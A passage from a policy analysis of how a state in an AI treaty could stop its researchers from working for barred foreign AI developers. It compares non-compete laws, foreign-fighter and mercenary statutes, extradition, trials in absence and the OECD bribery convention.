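| Joint papers | BIS policy exempts fundamental research | Covered | Covered only if they report banned research done with a barred developer |
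| Published code | BIS policy exempts it | No exemption | Exempt |

### Restricting people who know protected technology

Taiwan and South Korea restrict workers according to what they know. A 2022 Taiwanese law requires people who work with core technologies on government-funded projects to get permission before visiting mainland China, and the requirement can last for three years after they leave the project. Anyone who takes secrets about core technologies abroad can go to prison for up to 12 years. Taiwan also acts against recruiters. In 2021 its labour ministry told job websites to remove advertisements for jobs in China, and in 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegally poaching engineers.

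South Korea relies more on contracts. A 2022 law lets companies with strategic technologies designate key experts and agree with them that they will not join a foreign competitor for a set period. Korean courts had already enforced such promises in some cases. In February 2024 a court in Seoul ordered a former SK Hynix engineer, who had worked on memory chips for AI, to stop working for the American company Micron or pay ten million won (about $7,500) a day. He had promised in 2022 not to join a competitor for two years, so only about five months of the ban remained.

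Unlike a rule based on nationality, these systems can bind a foreigner who learned the technology in the country that runs them. M could require everyone who works on frontier models in its laboratories to sign a similar promise about barred developers. The promise would be of limited use against a foreign researcher who had left for good and kept no property in M. It would also not cover a recent graduate who had never worked in a laboratory and so had never signed it. California, home to several of the leading AI companies, refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so the United States would need a federal law to make such promises binding there.

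### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The US State Department estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked at the main weapons sites. In 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, and a sister centre later opened in Kyiv. The centres paid scientists to work on civilian projects, often sending the money directly to their bank accounts.

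The mass departure never came, but family, language and watchful security services also gave scientists reasons to stay. A survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005, gives better evidence of whether Western grants helped. About a fifth of the roughly 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists surveyed said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it, which suggests that the money helped, although grant winners may differ from other scientists in ways that a survey misses. The survey also measured only what scientists would consider, and few would ever have received an offer.

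It was difficult to direct the money to weapons scientists. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined a related programme at the Energy Department and found that more than half of the people paid in a large sample of projects claimed no weapons experience. Most of the centres' grants also paid for only part-time work, so a scientist could accept one and continue weapons work at his institute. An AI scheme would also attract people it was not meant for, because anyone with a degree in machine learning could claim to be thinking of moving to N.

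Cost would be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Paying 1,000 researchers $2 million a year each would cost $2 billion, which is within the range Belfield expected for a single frontier training run. But payments would probably influence well-paid AI researchers less than they did a Russian physicist in 1994, to whom a few hundred dollars a month made a great difference. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. If a wealthy developer in N were willing to offer that much for a particular person, a government scheme would probably be outbid. Payment would work better for the much larger group who would rather stay and mainly need interesting work, which MIRI's proposal for safer research placements would give them.

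### Speech, teaching and the right to work

Any ban on helping foreign developers will meet free-speech objections, most strongly in the United States. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The court treated source code as speech and found that requiring a licence before publication was unlawful censorship. It later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the constitution protects source code as speech. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks that Slashdot reprints, that banning freely available Chinese AI models could raise First Amendment questions.

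The Supreme Court has been more willing to allow restrictions on helping a particular organisation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) it upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The majority stressed that people could still say what they liked independently of the groups. M's ban would be more likely to survive in such a court if it covered services to barred developers but not independent publication. An American law that copied MIRI's ban on teaching and publishing would be in serious danger of being struck down.

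If publication is exempt, a researcher who finds a way to train models with half the computing power can help every barred developer at once by posting it on a public website. M could still restrict the experiments, because they are conduct and need chips that M can count. For teaching, the exclusion for catalogue courses is sensible because a university offers them to any qualified student. A private course for a barred developer's engineers is closer to consulting.

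The ban may also conflict with the right to choose an occupation. Germany's constitution and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect that right, but allow restrictions that are proportionate to their purpose. M could argue that the researcher may work for anyone else, in N or at home. She could answer that the agreement has already closed the frontier laboratories in M, so the ban abroad takes away the last place where she can practise her specialty. That is a good argument for compensating her, and there is a commercial precedent in Britain, where Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff on full pay for up to a year to stop them joining competitors.

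M could also soften the ban by granting licences. The American rule on chip plants allows them, although officials presume refusal. M might presume approval for work on safety testing or on models below the cap. It might also treat a request as approved if officials did not answer within 60 days, since a researcher with a job offer cannot wait a year. But M should not approve safety work too easily, because an engineer who learns how to make a large model behave may also make it more useful to the developer.

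### How many people the rule has to reach

A labour rule is worth adopting only if a developer would struggle to replace the people it loses. Teams are larger than David Luan's figure of fewer than 150 people. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000 contributors, though many of them must have worked on products, data or infrastructure. DeepSeek is a more useful comparison because it produced a competitive model with a small staff. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced just over 200 researchers named on its papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution.

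An American ban on working for DeepSeek would therefore have removed very few of its researchers. China is an extreme case because its university system is enormous. A smaller non-member state could not staff a frontier laboratory from its own graduates, so a ban applied jointly by several large countries would affect it more.

The rule would also have to deal with the many researchers in member states who are not citizens. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors of papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those at American institutions, about 38 percent took their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and permanent residents count as US persons. Still, a rule limited to citizens would leave a large share of the workforce free to work for foreign developers, and people from N who had trained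 in M would be the most likely to move to N.

A US order from June 2026 shows how hard it is to separate a laboratory's staff by nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted the company's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but its letter did not mention Fable 5.

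The order also matters because AI systems now do part of the research on new AI systems. A developer in N that can use a strong model for programming and experiments needs fewer engineers, so losing 20 of them to M's law would hurt it less. For a time, the rule might become more valuable when applied to the few people who decide what the systems should work on, since each of them can now direct far more work than before. If the systems get better at those decisions too, the rule will lose that added value, and the developer's progress will depend mainly on how many chips it has to run them.

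M would then need to control access to its models as well as the movement of its citizens. American law may not yet allow controls on access. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and that a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June order. An AI agreement could settle the question by requiring each member to stop barred developers from using its companies' models for research. But it could not prevent a laboratory in N from using its own chips to run capable models whose weights are already public, and the laboratory would not need to hire anyone from M to do so.

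## Foreign fighter laws as a precedent

A ban on working for barred developers has to stop people who want to go. Governments have struggled with that problem for two centuries, first in trying to keep citizens out of foreign armies and more recently out of terrorist groups. The newer laws are a close precedent for M's researcher because they punish leaving to join an organisation abroad, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's nationality clause punishes what a citizen does after she arrives. Nobody wrote these laws with AI in mind, so the comparisons with AI developers below are analogies.

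### Two centuries of enlistment laws

Britain passed its first Foreign Enlistment Act in 1819, after Spain complained about Britons joining the rebels in its American colonies. In *The Foreign Enlistment Act, International Law, and British Politics, 1819–2014*, Arielli, Frei and Van Hulle (2015) estimate that well over 5,000 sailed and conclude that the act did not deter them.

The *Foreign Enlistment Act 1870* replaced it and is still in force. It forbids British subjects "within or without Her Majesty's dominions" to join the forces of a foreign state at war with a country that is at peace with Britain. It is also an offence to leave Britain intending to join, or to persuade someone else to go. If a shipowner knowingly carries recruits, the authorities can detain the ship until he has stood trial and paid any fine. M could find nearly everything it needs in this Act, including an offence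 that is complete before the recruit has left.

The act has produced almost no convictions. In January 1937 the government warned that anyone who volunteered for the Spanish Civil War could go to prison for two years. According to Arielli and colleagues, more than three-quarters of the volunteers in the British Battalion joined after that warning. Officials referred eleven cases to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who pursued none, and civil servants later recalled that it had been hard to prove that someone leaving the country was going to fight. Hansard (1987) records that the director had brought no prosecutions under the act since 1957. In 2002 a minister told parliament that no prosecution had ever succeeded (Hansard, 2002). The Critic reports one successful prosecution, against the leader of the 1895 Jameson Raid into the Transvaal, but it was not for unlawful enlistment.

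Foreign policy also made the act harder to apply. The act applies to wars between states, so in a civil war the government first had to decide whether the rebels counted as a state, and that decision could offend an ally. In 1948 ministers avoided saying whether Britons could fight in Palestine, partly because the army wanted British officers to keep serving with Transjordan's Arab Legion. In February 2022 the Foreign Secretary said she would support Britons who volunteered to fight for Ukraine. According to the University of Oxford's *Foreign Enlistment*, she or her colleagues "hurriedly qualified" the remarks. M would be similarly tempted whenever a barred developer was based in a friendly country, and it could keep its law but never name the developer.

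Other treaty members would notice if a state could rarely enforce its law on citizens' conduct abroad. After Angola tried captured British mercenaries in 1976, a committee under the judge Lord Diplock recommended abolishing Britain's foreign enlistment offence, but Parliament left the law unchanged. The committee doubted that an offence almost impossible to prosecute would satisfy a foreign government angry about British mercenaries.

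The American neutrality laws, which date from 1794, have a bigger gap because they cover only acts inside the United States. Just Security's *American Fighters, Ukraine, and the Neutrality Act* explains that violations carry up to three years in prison. An American may commit a crime by enlisting in a foreign army while in Minneapolis, but not by enlisting on a day trip to Montreal. Attorney General Robert Kennedy said in 1961 that Congress had never designed these laws to stop individuals from leaving to fight for a cause. The article recommends that Congress remove the geographic limit, since a recruit can now apply on a website from anywhere. If an AI law had the same limit, M's researcher could avoid it by signing her contract after she landed in N.

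Prosecutors have had more success with plots organised at home. In May 2026 a Florida jury convicted four men over the 2021 assassination of President Jovenel Moïse of Haiti. *Four people convicted of conspiracy in US trial* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the verdict included violations of the Neutrality Act, and that prosecutors described South Florida as a centre for planning and financing the plot. The case suggests that M could convict a recruiter or paymaster who worked from its own territory, but it is less useful as a precedent against an engineer who arranges her own travel.

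### The mercenary convention

About two dozen foreign mercenaries, mostly Colombians, carried out the attack on Moïse. The UN General Assembly's 1989 *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* already made it an offence to recruit or pay mercenaries, as well as to fight as one. Members must extend their jurisdiction to offences by their nationals, and must prosecute or extradite any suspect they find on their territory.

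The definition of a mercenary is the treaty's weak point. In an armed conflict, a person must meet five conditions to count as one. He must have been recruited specially to fight, and he must be motivated mainly by private gain and have a promise of much higher pay than comparable local soldiers. He must also be a foreigner to the conflict, not belong to either side's armed forces, and not be there on official duty for another state's army. A government can therefore exempt its foreign recruits by enrolling them in its army. The British Foreign Office complained in 2002 that a very similar definition was unworkable because prosecutors could hardly ever prove a person's motive. An AI offence should not depend on motive either, because M's researcher could say that she moved to N for the science rather than the salary, and she might well be telling the truth.

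Few states have joined the treaty. It took nearly twelve years to get the 22 ratifications it needed to enter into force, and the United Nations treaty register lists 37 parties, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. Germany and Poland signed in 1990 but never ratified it.

Colombia does not yet appear in the register, although a UN working group welcomed its ratification after a visit in March 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. The working group estimated that recruiters had hired more than 10,000 Colombians in a decade, nearly all former soldiers or police. MercoPress' *UN warns* (2026) puts the pay at $2,000 to $6,000 a month. Colombia's new law is too recent to have shown any effect. Those wages will also give people a reason to break it, as a laboratory's wages would give people a reason to break M's law.

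### What Resolution 2178 requires

On 24 September 2014 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2178 against foreign fighters, which, like Resolution 1540, binds every UN member. UN monitors estimated that by then more than 13,000 foreigners from over 80 countries had joined Islamic State (ISIL) and the Al-Nusra Front in Syria and Iraq. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014) reproduces the resolution's text. Paragraph 6 of the resolution obliges all states to make the conduct in the table a serious criminal offence.

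| Conduct | Whom the law must cover | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling, or trying to travel, to another country | The state's nationals, and anyone setting out from its territory | Purpose of taking part in terrorist acts, preparing them, or giving or receiving terrorist training |
| Providing or collecting money for the travel | Its nationals, and anyone in its territory | Intention or knowledge that the money will pay for such travel |
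| Organising the travel or helping with it, including recruitment | Its nationals, and anyone in its territory | Wilful help with travel for such a purpose |

Attempting to travel is also an offence, so police can arrest a man at the departure gate. The offence covers travelling to receive training, even if he doesn't plan to fight. The funding offence covers money given "directly or indirectly", which could include paying for a friend's ticket through someone else.

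The resolution requires states to create offences covering "terrorist acts" but does not define the term. The duty is not limited to ISIL and Al-Nusra, which the resolution names as urgent concerns, or to the people and groups on a UN committee's list of those linked to Al-Qaida. Each government uses its own definition, and a repressive government can apply the offence to its opponents. An AI agreement could avoid this problem more easily, because FLOP are easier to define than terrorism.

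Another gap would matter more to M. The travel offence concerns people who go to a state "other than their States of residence or nationality". It does not cover a man with French and Tunisian passports who leaves Paris to join a group in Tunisia, and the preamble only urges states to act in such cases. An AI agreement that copied this wording would exempt a citizen of both M and N who moved to N, and a citizen of N who trained and worked in M and then went home. These are probably the people most likely to move.

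The resolution also requires states to refuse entry or transit to anyone they reasonably believe to be travelling for these purposes, except their own nationals and permanent residents. This requirement depends on universal membership. Turkey had a duty to stop recruits on their way to Syria, but a non-member state would have no duty to stop M's researcher from changing planes on her way to N.

### Passenger data and people who came back

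Three years later ISIL had lost most of its territory, and governments worried about where its members would go next. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396 (2017)* requires states to make airlines hand over advance passenger information, mainly passport data and flight details. States must also develop the ability to analyse passenger name records, the fuller files airlines create when people book. They must keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists and build systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images.

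The council used weaker language about returnees. It "calls upon" states to assess and investigate suspects who arrive, including family members, and to develop plans for prosecuting and reintegrating them. An earlier resolution already required states to bring people who take part in terrorism to justice, but they kept considerable freedom in how to handle a particular returnee. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia's delegate insisted that rehabilitation must not replace criminal accountability.

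The data rules affect everyone who flies. EDRi, a European digital rights group, objected to the resolution on that ground in *UN Security Council mandates worldwide air traveller profiling* (2018). M would gain little from such data. Passenger records can show that a machine learning engineer flew to N, but thousands of tourists and business travellers fly there too, and she could do much of the work from her flat in M.

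### How many went and how many faced trial

In 2018 Joana Cook and Gina Vale of King's College London counted 41,490 people from 80 countries who had joined Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. About 7,400 of them, or 18 percent, had returned home. The total is about three times the UN's 2014 figure, partly because Cook and Vale included women and children and because many people who had left earlier became known only later. It therefore doesn't show how many people left after Resolution 2178. The flow fell sharply from about 2015, but Turkey was tightening its border by then and Islamic State was losing the war, so nobody can say how much the new offences contributed.

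Britain and the United States have some of the clearer national figures.

| Country | Travelled | Returned | Prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, government estimates to 2018 | About 900 | About 360 | About 40 convicted |
| United States, cases traced by George Washington University to 2018 | 64 | 12 | 9 charged |

About one in nine British returnees had been convicted, while three in four American returnees had faced charges. The gap is partly due to the American researchers' heavy reliance on court records to identify travellers, which made people who weren't prosecuted less likely to appear in their data. The British government also said that many of the returnees had come back early in the war and no longer seemed dangerous. In addition, the FBI could investigate a dozen people far more thoroughly than British police could investigate hundreds.

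The British experience is probably the better guide for M. A country with a large AI industry might have hundreds of citizens working at foreign laboratories, and its prosecutors would choose a few cases to prosecute.

### Charging what happened at home

Resolution 2396 acknowledges that states have trouble getting "admissible evidence, including digital and physical evidence, from conflict zones". British detectives could not visit Raqqa to interview witnesses, and the Syrian government could not help them. Soldiers sometimes found documents or phones, but often could not show a court who had handled them since. Intelligence agencies knew more than they would reveal in public. Prosecutors might therefore know that a man had spent a year with ISIL but be unable to prove anything he did there.

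Prosecutors charged what they could prove, which was often what a fighter had done before he left. Arielli and colleagues note that the Britons tried over Syria in 2014 were charged under the Terrorism Act 2006, not the Foreign Enlistment Act. Section 5 of the 2006 act covers any conduct in preparation for terrorism and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Mashudur Choudhury of Portsmouth, the first Briton convicted over the Syrian war, had gone to Syria in October 2013 and come home within weeks. The jury convicted him in May 2014 on evidence of his plans, including his messages, and did not need to find that he had fought anyone.

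American prosecutors relied on the ban on "material support" for terrorist groups, which the Supreme Court had upheld in 2010. Support includes providing personnel, and a recruit can be charged with providing himself. German prosecutors often charged membership of a foreign terrorist organisation. The court then has to decide whether the accused joined, and evidence such as a payment from the group or a photograph with a flag may help.

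Australia went furthest in reducing what prosecutors must prove. A 2014 law lets its government declare areas where a terrorist group is active, and being in a declared area can bring ten years in prison. The government declared Raqqa province that December. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as aid work, journalism and visiting family. M could similarly make it an offence to be on the payroll of a named developer, with exceptions for staff such as cooks and cleaners. Prosecutors would then not have to prove what an employee did inside a laboratory they cannot enter.

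Recruiters and funders were sometimes easier to convict because they had stayed at home. In 2016 a court in Sydney sentenced Hamdi Alqudsi to eight years in prison for helping seven men travel to fight in Syria. The funding offences could be harsh. In 2019 a London jury convicted John Letts and Sally Lane for sending £223 to their son Jack, who was in ISIL territory. They said they had feared for his life, and the judge suspended their sentences. If M made it a crime to support a citizen who worked for a barred developer, it would have to decide how to treat parents who paid that citizen's rent.

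### Taking away passports and citizenship

Governments prefer to stop recruits from leaving rather than prosecute them later. In January 2014 a British peer, Lord Marlesford, proposed amending the Foreign Enlistment Act to take passports from people suspected of planning to fight abroad. Parliament instead passed the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, which lets police at a port take the passport of someone they reasonably suspect of leaving to engage in terrorism. They may keep it for 14 days, or up to 30 if a court agrees.

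Opponents cite Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. They add that police may act against a traveller who has committed no crime, on intelligence the traveller never sees. Governments reply that the same article allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for national security, and that a few weeks without a passport is mild compared with an arrest.

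M could make the same argument about a researcher, but it would be weaker. Two weeks' delay might break up a group of friends heading for a war, whereas a laboratory will hold a job open for months. M would therefore need to keep her passport for years, which is much harder to call necessary when M could fine or prosecute her instead. M would also be following unattractive examples. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to scientists, and in March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. Keeping her at home would have one legal advantage, because M's ordinary territorial law would cover everything she then did for the developer.

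Some governments went further and took away citizenship. Under a 1940 US law described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nationals and Foreign Military Service*, Americans who served in a foreign army without permission lost their nationality, but only if they had or acquired the nationality of the country they served. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not take away a person's citizenship without that person's consent.

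British ministers may remove a person's citizenship when they consider it conducive to the public good. They used this power against 104 people in 2017, far more than in the years just before or after. The law generally forbids them to make anyone stateless. Since 2014, however, they have been allowed to do so to naturalised citizens who have seriously harmed the country's interests, if they reasonably believe the person can become a citizen of another country.

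The general rule may give little protection, as the best-known case shows. Shamima Begum left London for Syria in 2015, aged 15, and lost her British citizenship in 2019. The government argued that she was also a citizen of Bangladesh through her parents. Bangladesh denied this and said it would not admit her, but British courts upheld the decision, and she remained in a Syrian camp. Jack Letts also lost his British citizenship in 2019. He was a Canadian citizen too, and Canada accused Britain of offloading its responsibilities. Critics also say the power creates a lower class of citizen, because it cannot be used against Britons who have no other nationality and could not acquire one. The government answers that people who join a hostile group have failed in their own duties as citizens, and that the public is safer if they cannot return.

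An AI agreement should not copy the penalty of removing citizenship. M's authority over its researcher in N rests on her being M's citizen. If M revoked her citizenship, she could keep working in N without breaking M's law, and M could punish her only for what she had done before. N would probably give a valued researcher a passport, so the penalty might barely affect her, whereas it left Begum in a camp.

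### A laboratory that its host wants

The two cases differ most in how other governments see the organisation. Almost every government treats ISIL as an enemy, including those of the countries where it operated. But a barred developer may be a listed company that pays taxes and is openly on good terms with N's government.

| Point | Joining ISIL | Joining a barred developer |
|---|---|---|
| States that must punish it | Every UN member | Members of the AI agreement only |
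| Attitude of the host state | Iraq asked other countries to stop the recruits | N may offer visas and tax breaks |
| Evidence of joining | Scarce, often from messages or captured files | Contracts, payslips and published papers |
| Evidence of what the person did | Scarce | Scarce, unless the developer publishes it |
| Main fear about a returnee | An attack at home | Very little |
| Working from home | Possible for propaganda and fundraising | Possible for much of the research |

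M could best adapt the travel offence by changing the act that completes it. Flying to N proves nothing by itself, so M could instead make it a crime to accept a job with a developer M has named, whether the citizen accepts in M or abroad. Prosecutors would often find the offer letter in the citizen's email, without needing N's help. Covering acceptance abroad would avoid the gap in the American neutrality laws, and covering acceptance at home would let M act before the citizen leaves.

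Penalties for recruiters carry over too, though they would reach fewer people. ISIL relied partly on supporters in European cities, whom police could arrest. A laboratory's own staff can recruit by video call from N, so M could reach only the headhunters, relocation firms and job websites on its territory. The funding offence fits badly because fighters and their friends often had to find the money for the journey, while a laboratory pays its recruits. A ban on investing in the developer would therefore do more than a ban on buying a recruit's ticket.

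The heavy sentences would be hard to justify. Juries accept long terms for helping a group that beheads hostages, but they might be unwilling to send a young engineer to prison for ten years for cleaning a chatbot's data, and judges would ask whether the sentence was proportionate. Lower sentences would also cause a problem, because some countries prosecute conduct abroad only when the crime is serious.

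The threat of a charge at home would probably deter researchers from M more than it deterred people who left for ISIL. Many of those people did not expect to come back, and some burned their passports on film, whereas most researchers want to visit their parents, keep their pensions and perhaps take a job at home later. But the same threat gives a researcher who has already gone to N a reason to stay there and keep working. Governments were often content for fighters to stay away, but M would want its researcher back as soon as possible. Its warning letter could promise not to prosecute her if she left N within, say, 90 days, and M could offer later returnees a lighter penalty in exchange for a full account of their work. M might also learn more about the training run from these accounts than its inspectors could from outside N.

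## Prosecuting and penalising people and companies abroad

Suppose M's researcher ignores the warning letter and keeps her job in N. To punish her, M has to prove what she did, bring her to court or try her in her absence, and then collect the penalty. It has to do most of this without N's help.

| Step | What M can do alone | What another member state can add | What needs N's help |
|---|---|---|---|
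| Detection | Read papers, profiles and tax records | Pass on tips and travel records | Payroll and visa records |
| Evidence | Get emails and bank records kept in M | Get records and testimony there | Searching the laboratory, questioning its staff |
| Custody | Arrest her when she comes home | Arrest her on a visit and extradite her | Arrest in N |
| Trial | Try her in her absence, if M's law allows it | Question witnesses for M's court | Compelling witnesses in N to testify |
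| Punishment | Seize property in M, cancel licences | Seize property there | Collecting from her salary or bank in N |

### Proving what she did

M's officials could probably learn where she works from her papers and online profiles. Unlike most countries, the United States also gets a yearly tax return from its citizens abroad, because it taxes them wherever they live, though privacy rules limit what the tax office may pass on.

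M would find it harder to prove exactly what work she did. It would normally ask N for mutual legal assistance, which is help with another state's criminal case, such as searching an office or questioning a witness. Many of these treaties let a state refuse a search if the conduct is legal under its own law, and N would refuse. So M would have to rely on her offer letter, bank transfers, emails stored by companies in member states, and former colleagues who had come home.

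Evidence about events abroad can also fail at trial. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) describes how an American jury convicted Ramón Rovirosa of bribery involving Mexico's state oil company. In April 2026 the judge acquitted him because prosecutors had used WhatsApp messages translated from Spanish without calling the translators as witnesses. The government has appealed.

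M could avoid some of these problems by creating a duty that is easy to check at home, such as requiring citizens to register any job with a foreign AI developer. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that a citizen had such a job and had not registered it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, took a similar approach in its 1997 treaty against bribing foreign officials, which requires members to punish companies that falsify their accounts to hide bribes. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) note that false accounting usually happens in the company's home country, even when the bribery happens elsewhere.

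### Why N would not extradite her

Extradition is the surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial. States normally extradite only under a treaty, and M and N may not have one. If they do, the treaty will almost certainly require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both states. Courts usually compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences, but no offence in N covers a large training run. M's request would therefore fail, even if M's law allowed a long sentence.

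Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, relied on this rule in the 1920s. He moved to France in 1924 during the Teapot Dome scandal, in which a cabinet secretary took bribes from oil companies. President Coolidge later signed a warrant for his extradition on charges about his tax returns. According to TIME's *Fugitive Blackmer*, he was not worried, because French law treated a false statement as perjury only if the person swore it before a judge. France did disapprove of tax fraud, whereas N may be paying for part of the researcher's laboratory.

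M might do better to charge her with a crime that N also punishes, such as stealing code from her former employer in M. But under the usual rule of specialty, a state may try an extradited person only for the offences named in its request, unless the state that handed the person over agrees to other charges. M could try her for the theft but not for her work in N. M would have no such charge to bring against someone who took nothing but her own knowledge.

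Many states, including France, Brazil and China, generally refuse to extradite their own citizens. This might protect a colleague from another member state who had recruited people in M and then gone home, but it would not protect the researcher in N while she was a foreigner there. Article 10 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) requires a member that refuses extradition only because the suspect is its national to send the case to its own prosecutors. They may still decide not to charge him, but the government can't ignore the request.

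### Arrest in another member state

The researcher will probably travel, and if she attends a conference in state P, which has joined the agreement, M can ask P to arrest and extradite her. P also bans large training runs, so dual criminality looks easy to satisfy. But P's judges may ask whether P's law would have covered the same work if done abroad.

Spain wanted to try Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, for torture, and British police arrested him in London. In 1999 the House of Lords held that Britain could extradite him only for torture after late 1988, because British law had not covered torture abroad before then. The ruling eliminated most of the charges. P could cause the same problem if it had banned training at home but failed to extend the ban to its citizens abroad. Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have left this gap in their own laws.

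The OECD convention avoids this by treating dual criminality as satisfied whenever the offence falls within the treaty's definition of bribery. It applies a similar rule to legal assistance. An AI agreement could copy both rules, which would bind P but not N.

Extradition treaties commonly cover only offences that carry at least a year in prison, so the OECD convention requires prison terms long enough to allow extradition. MIRI's draft lets each member choose its own penalties, and a member that chose only fines might be unable to have suspects extradited from abroad.

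P may also suffer for helping. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, as she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. She argued that Canada had no matching sanctions, but a judge ruled in 2020 that the conduct amounted to fraud, a crime in both countries. China detained two Canadians within days of her arrest and released them in September 2021, when she reached an agreement with American prosecutors and flew home. Canada had no dispute of its own with Meng, and a small member state in that position might prefer to let M's researcher give her talk and leave.

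### Fining a citizen who stays away

Some countries, including France and Italy, can try a defendant in her absence. European human rights law generally entitles her to a new trial if she did not know about the first one. American courts normally won't begin a criminal trial unless the defendant is present.

A conviction in absence mainly restricts travel. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans over the CIA's kidnapping of a cleric in Milan. The United States handed none of them over, but Portuguese police detained one, Sabrina de Sousa, at Lisbon airport in 2015. M's researcher would risk detention in every member state, so if the agreement had many members, there would be few countries where she could safely hold a conference.

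The American government also penalised Blackmer for failing to appear as a witness at a Teapot Dome trial. A 1926 law let courts summon citizens from abroad, and an American consul in France handed him a subpoena and offered him his travel costs. When he did not come, the court ordered him to explain why it should not punish him for contempt, and marshals seized some of his property in the United States. After he ignored two subpoenas, the court fined him $30,000 for each, to be paid from that property. Together, the fines would be worth more than $1 million today.

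In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the contempt fines. Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, and the justices thought merely giving him notice in France was "in no sense an invasion" of French rights. They also held that contempt was not an ordinary criminal prosecution, so the hearing could go ahead without him once he had received notice and a chance to attend.

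M could use this method without help from N. It could order the researcher to come home and testify about her employer, then fine her if she refused, though it could not convict her of illegal AI work this way. To fine her, the court would need proof only that she had received the order and stayed away. She could reasonably object that the order was a trap, so M should promise not to arrest her while she testified. N might dispute the American view that delivering such an order is harmless. Switzerland, for example, can prosecute people who carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission.

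Neither the fines nor the other measures against Blackmer brought him home. TIME's *Lines Lacking* reports that the government took his passport, and TIME's *Iron Country* reports that it claimed about $8.5 million in taxes and penalties. He stayed in France for 25 years, then flew back voluntarily to face the tax charges. According to TIME's *Reckoning Day*, he was old and half-blind when he was sentenced, and his doctor said that prison would kill him. The prosecutor conceded that the evidence was perhaps too weak, and the judge fined him $20,000 and let him go.

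Blackmer was very rich, and a junior engineer whose savings were all in M might come home much sooner. A senior researcher who used to work for a private laboratory in M may still own shares in it that she can't sell before she leaves, and these could be worth far more than her house. M's courts could freeze the shares when the warning letter went out, provided the law gave her a quick way to challenge the order.

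### Licences and public contracts

M can penalise some people and companies without collecting anything from them, by withdrawing benefits it controls. It could refuse the researcher a security clearance, research grants or a government job when she returned. For companies, the OECD's commentaries suggest exclusion from public aid and public contracts, supervision by a court, and forced closure. M could impose all of these on the parent company, as well as fining it for what its subsidiary did. M could also refuse to buy from the barred developer itself, because a government may choose its own suppliers without claiming any power over N's companies.

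Such a ban works better when others honour it. Since 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks have generally applied one another's longer bans on corrupt contractors. Members of an AI agreement could do the same. A developer barred in M would then lose its government customers in every member state. This would hurt a developer that sold widely abroad, but not one whose main customer was N's army.

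### What the bribery convention requires

The OECD convention provides the best data on how a duty to punish conduct abroad works in practice. Its members have reported their cases since 1999 and together account for more than two-thirds of world exports.

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's rule on nationals is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Under Article 4, a member must be able to prosecute its nationals for bribery abroad only if it already prosecutes them for other offences abroad, and it may apply the same conditions. If one of those conditions is dual criminality, the commentaries treat it as met when the act was unlawful where it happened. A member must also be able to prosecute bribery committed even partly on its territory, and the commentaries say this should not require an extensive physical link.

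Article 2 requires members to make companies liable for bribery. Countries whose law does not recognise crimes by companies may use non-criminal penalties, provided these are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". An AI agreement could use the same compromise to cover the parent company without a long argument about criminal law.

Drafters should not copy the convention's exception for local law. According to the commentaries, a payment is not an offence if the written law of the official's country permits or requires it. This does little harm in the convention because hardly any country has a law that permits bribes. But in an AI agreement, N could use such an exception to free the researcher from M's law, as it could with the similar exception in American discrimination law.

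Bribery is also easier to punish because the host country is usually a victim. The OECD's *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026) examines 31 cases since 2008 in which two or more countries coordinated their penalties. Since 2019, nearly 86 percent of these cases have included a country whose own officials took the bribes. Such countries have received about $12.6 billion of the money recovered. N would have no similar reason to help M, so an AI agreement would probably achieve no more than the bribery figures show.

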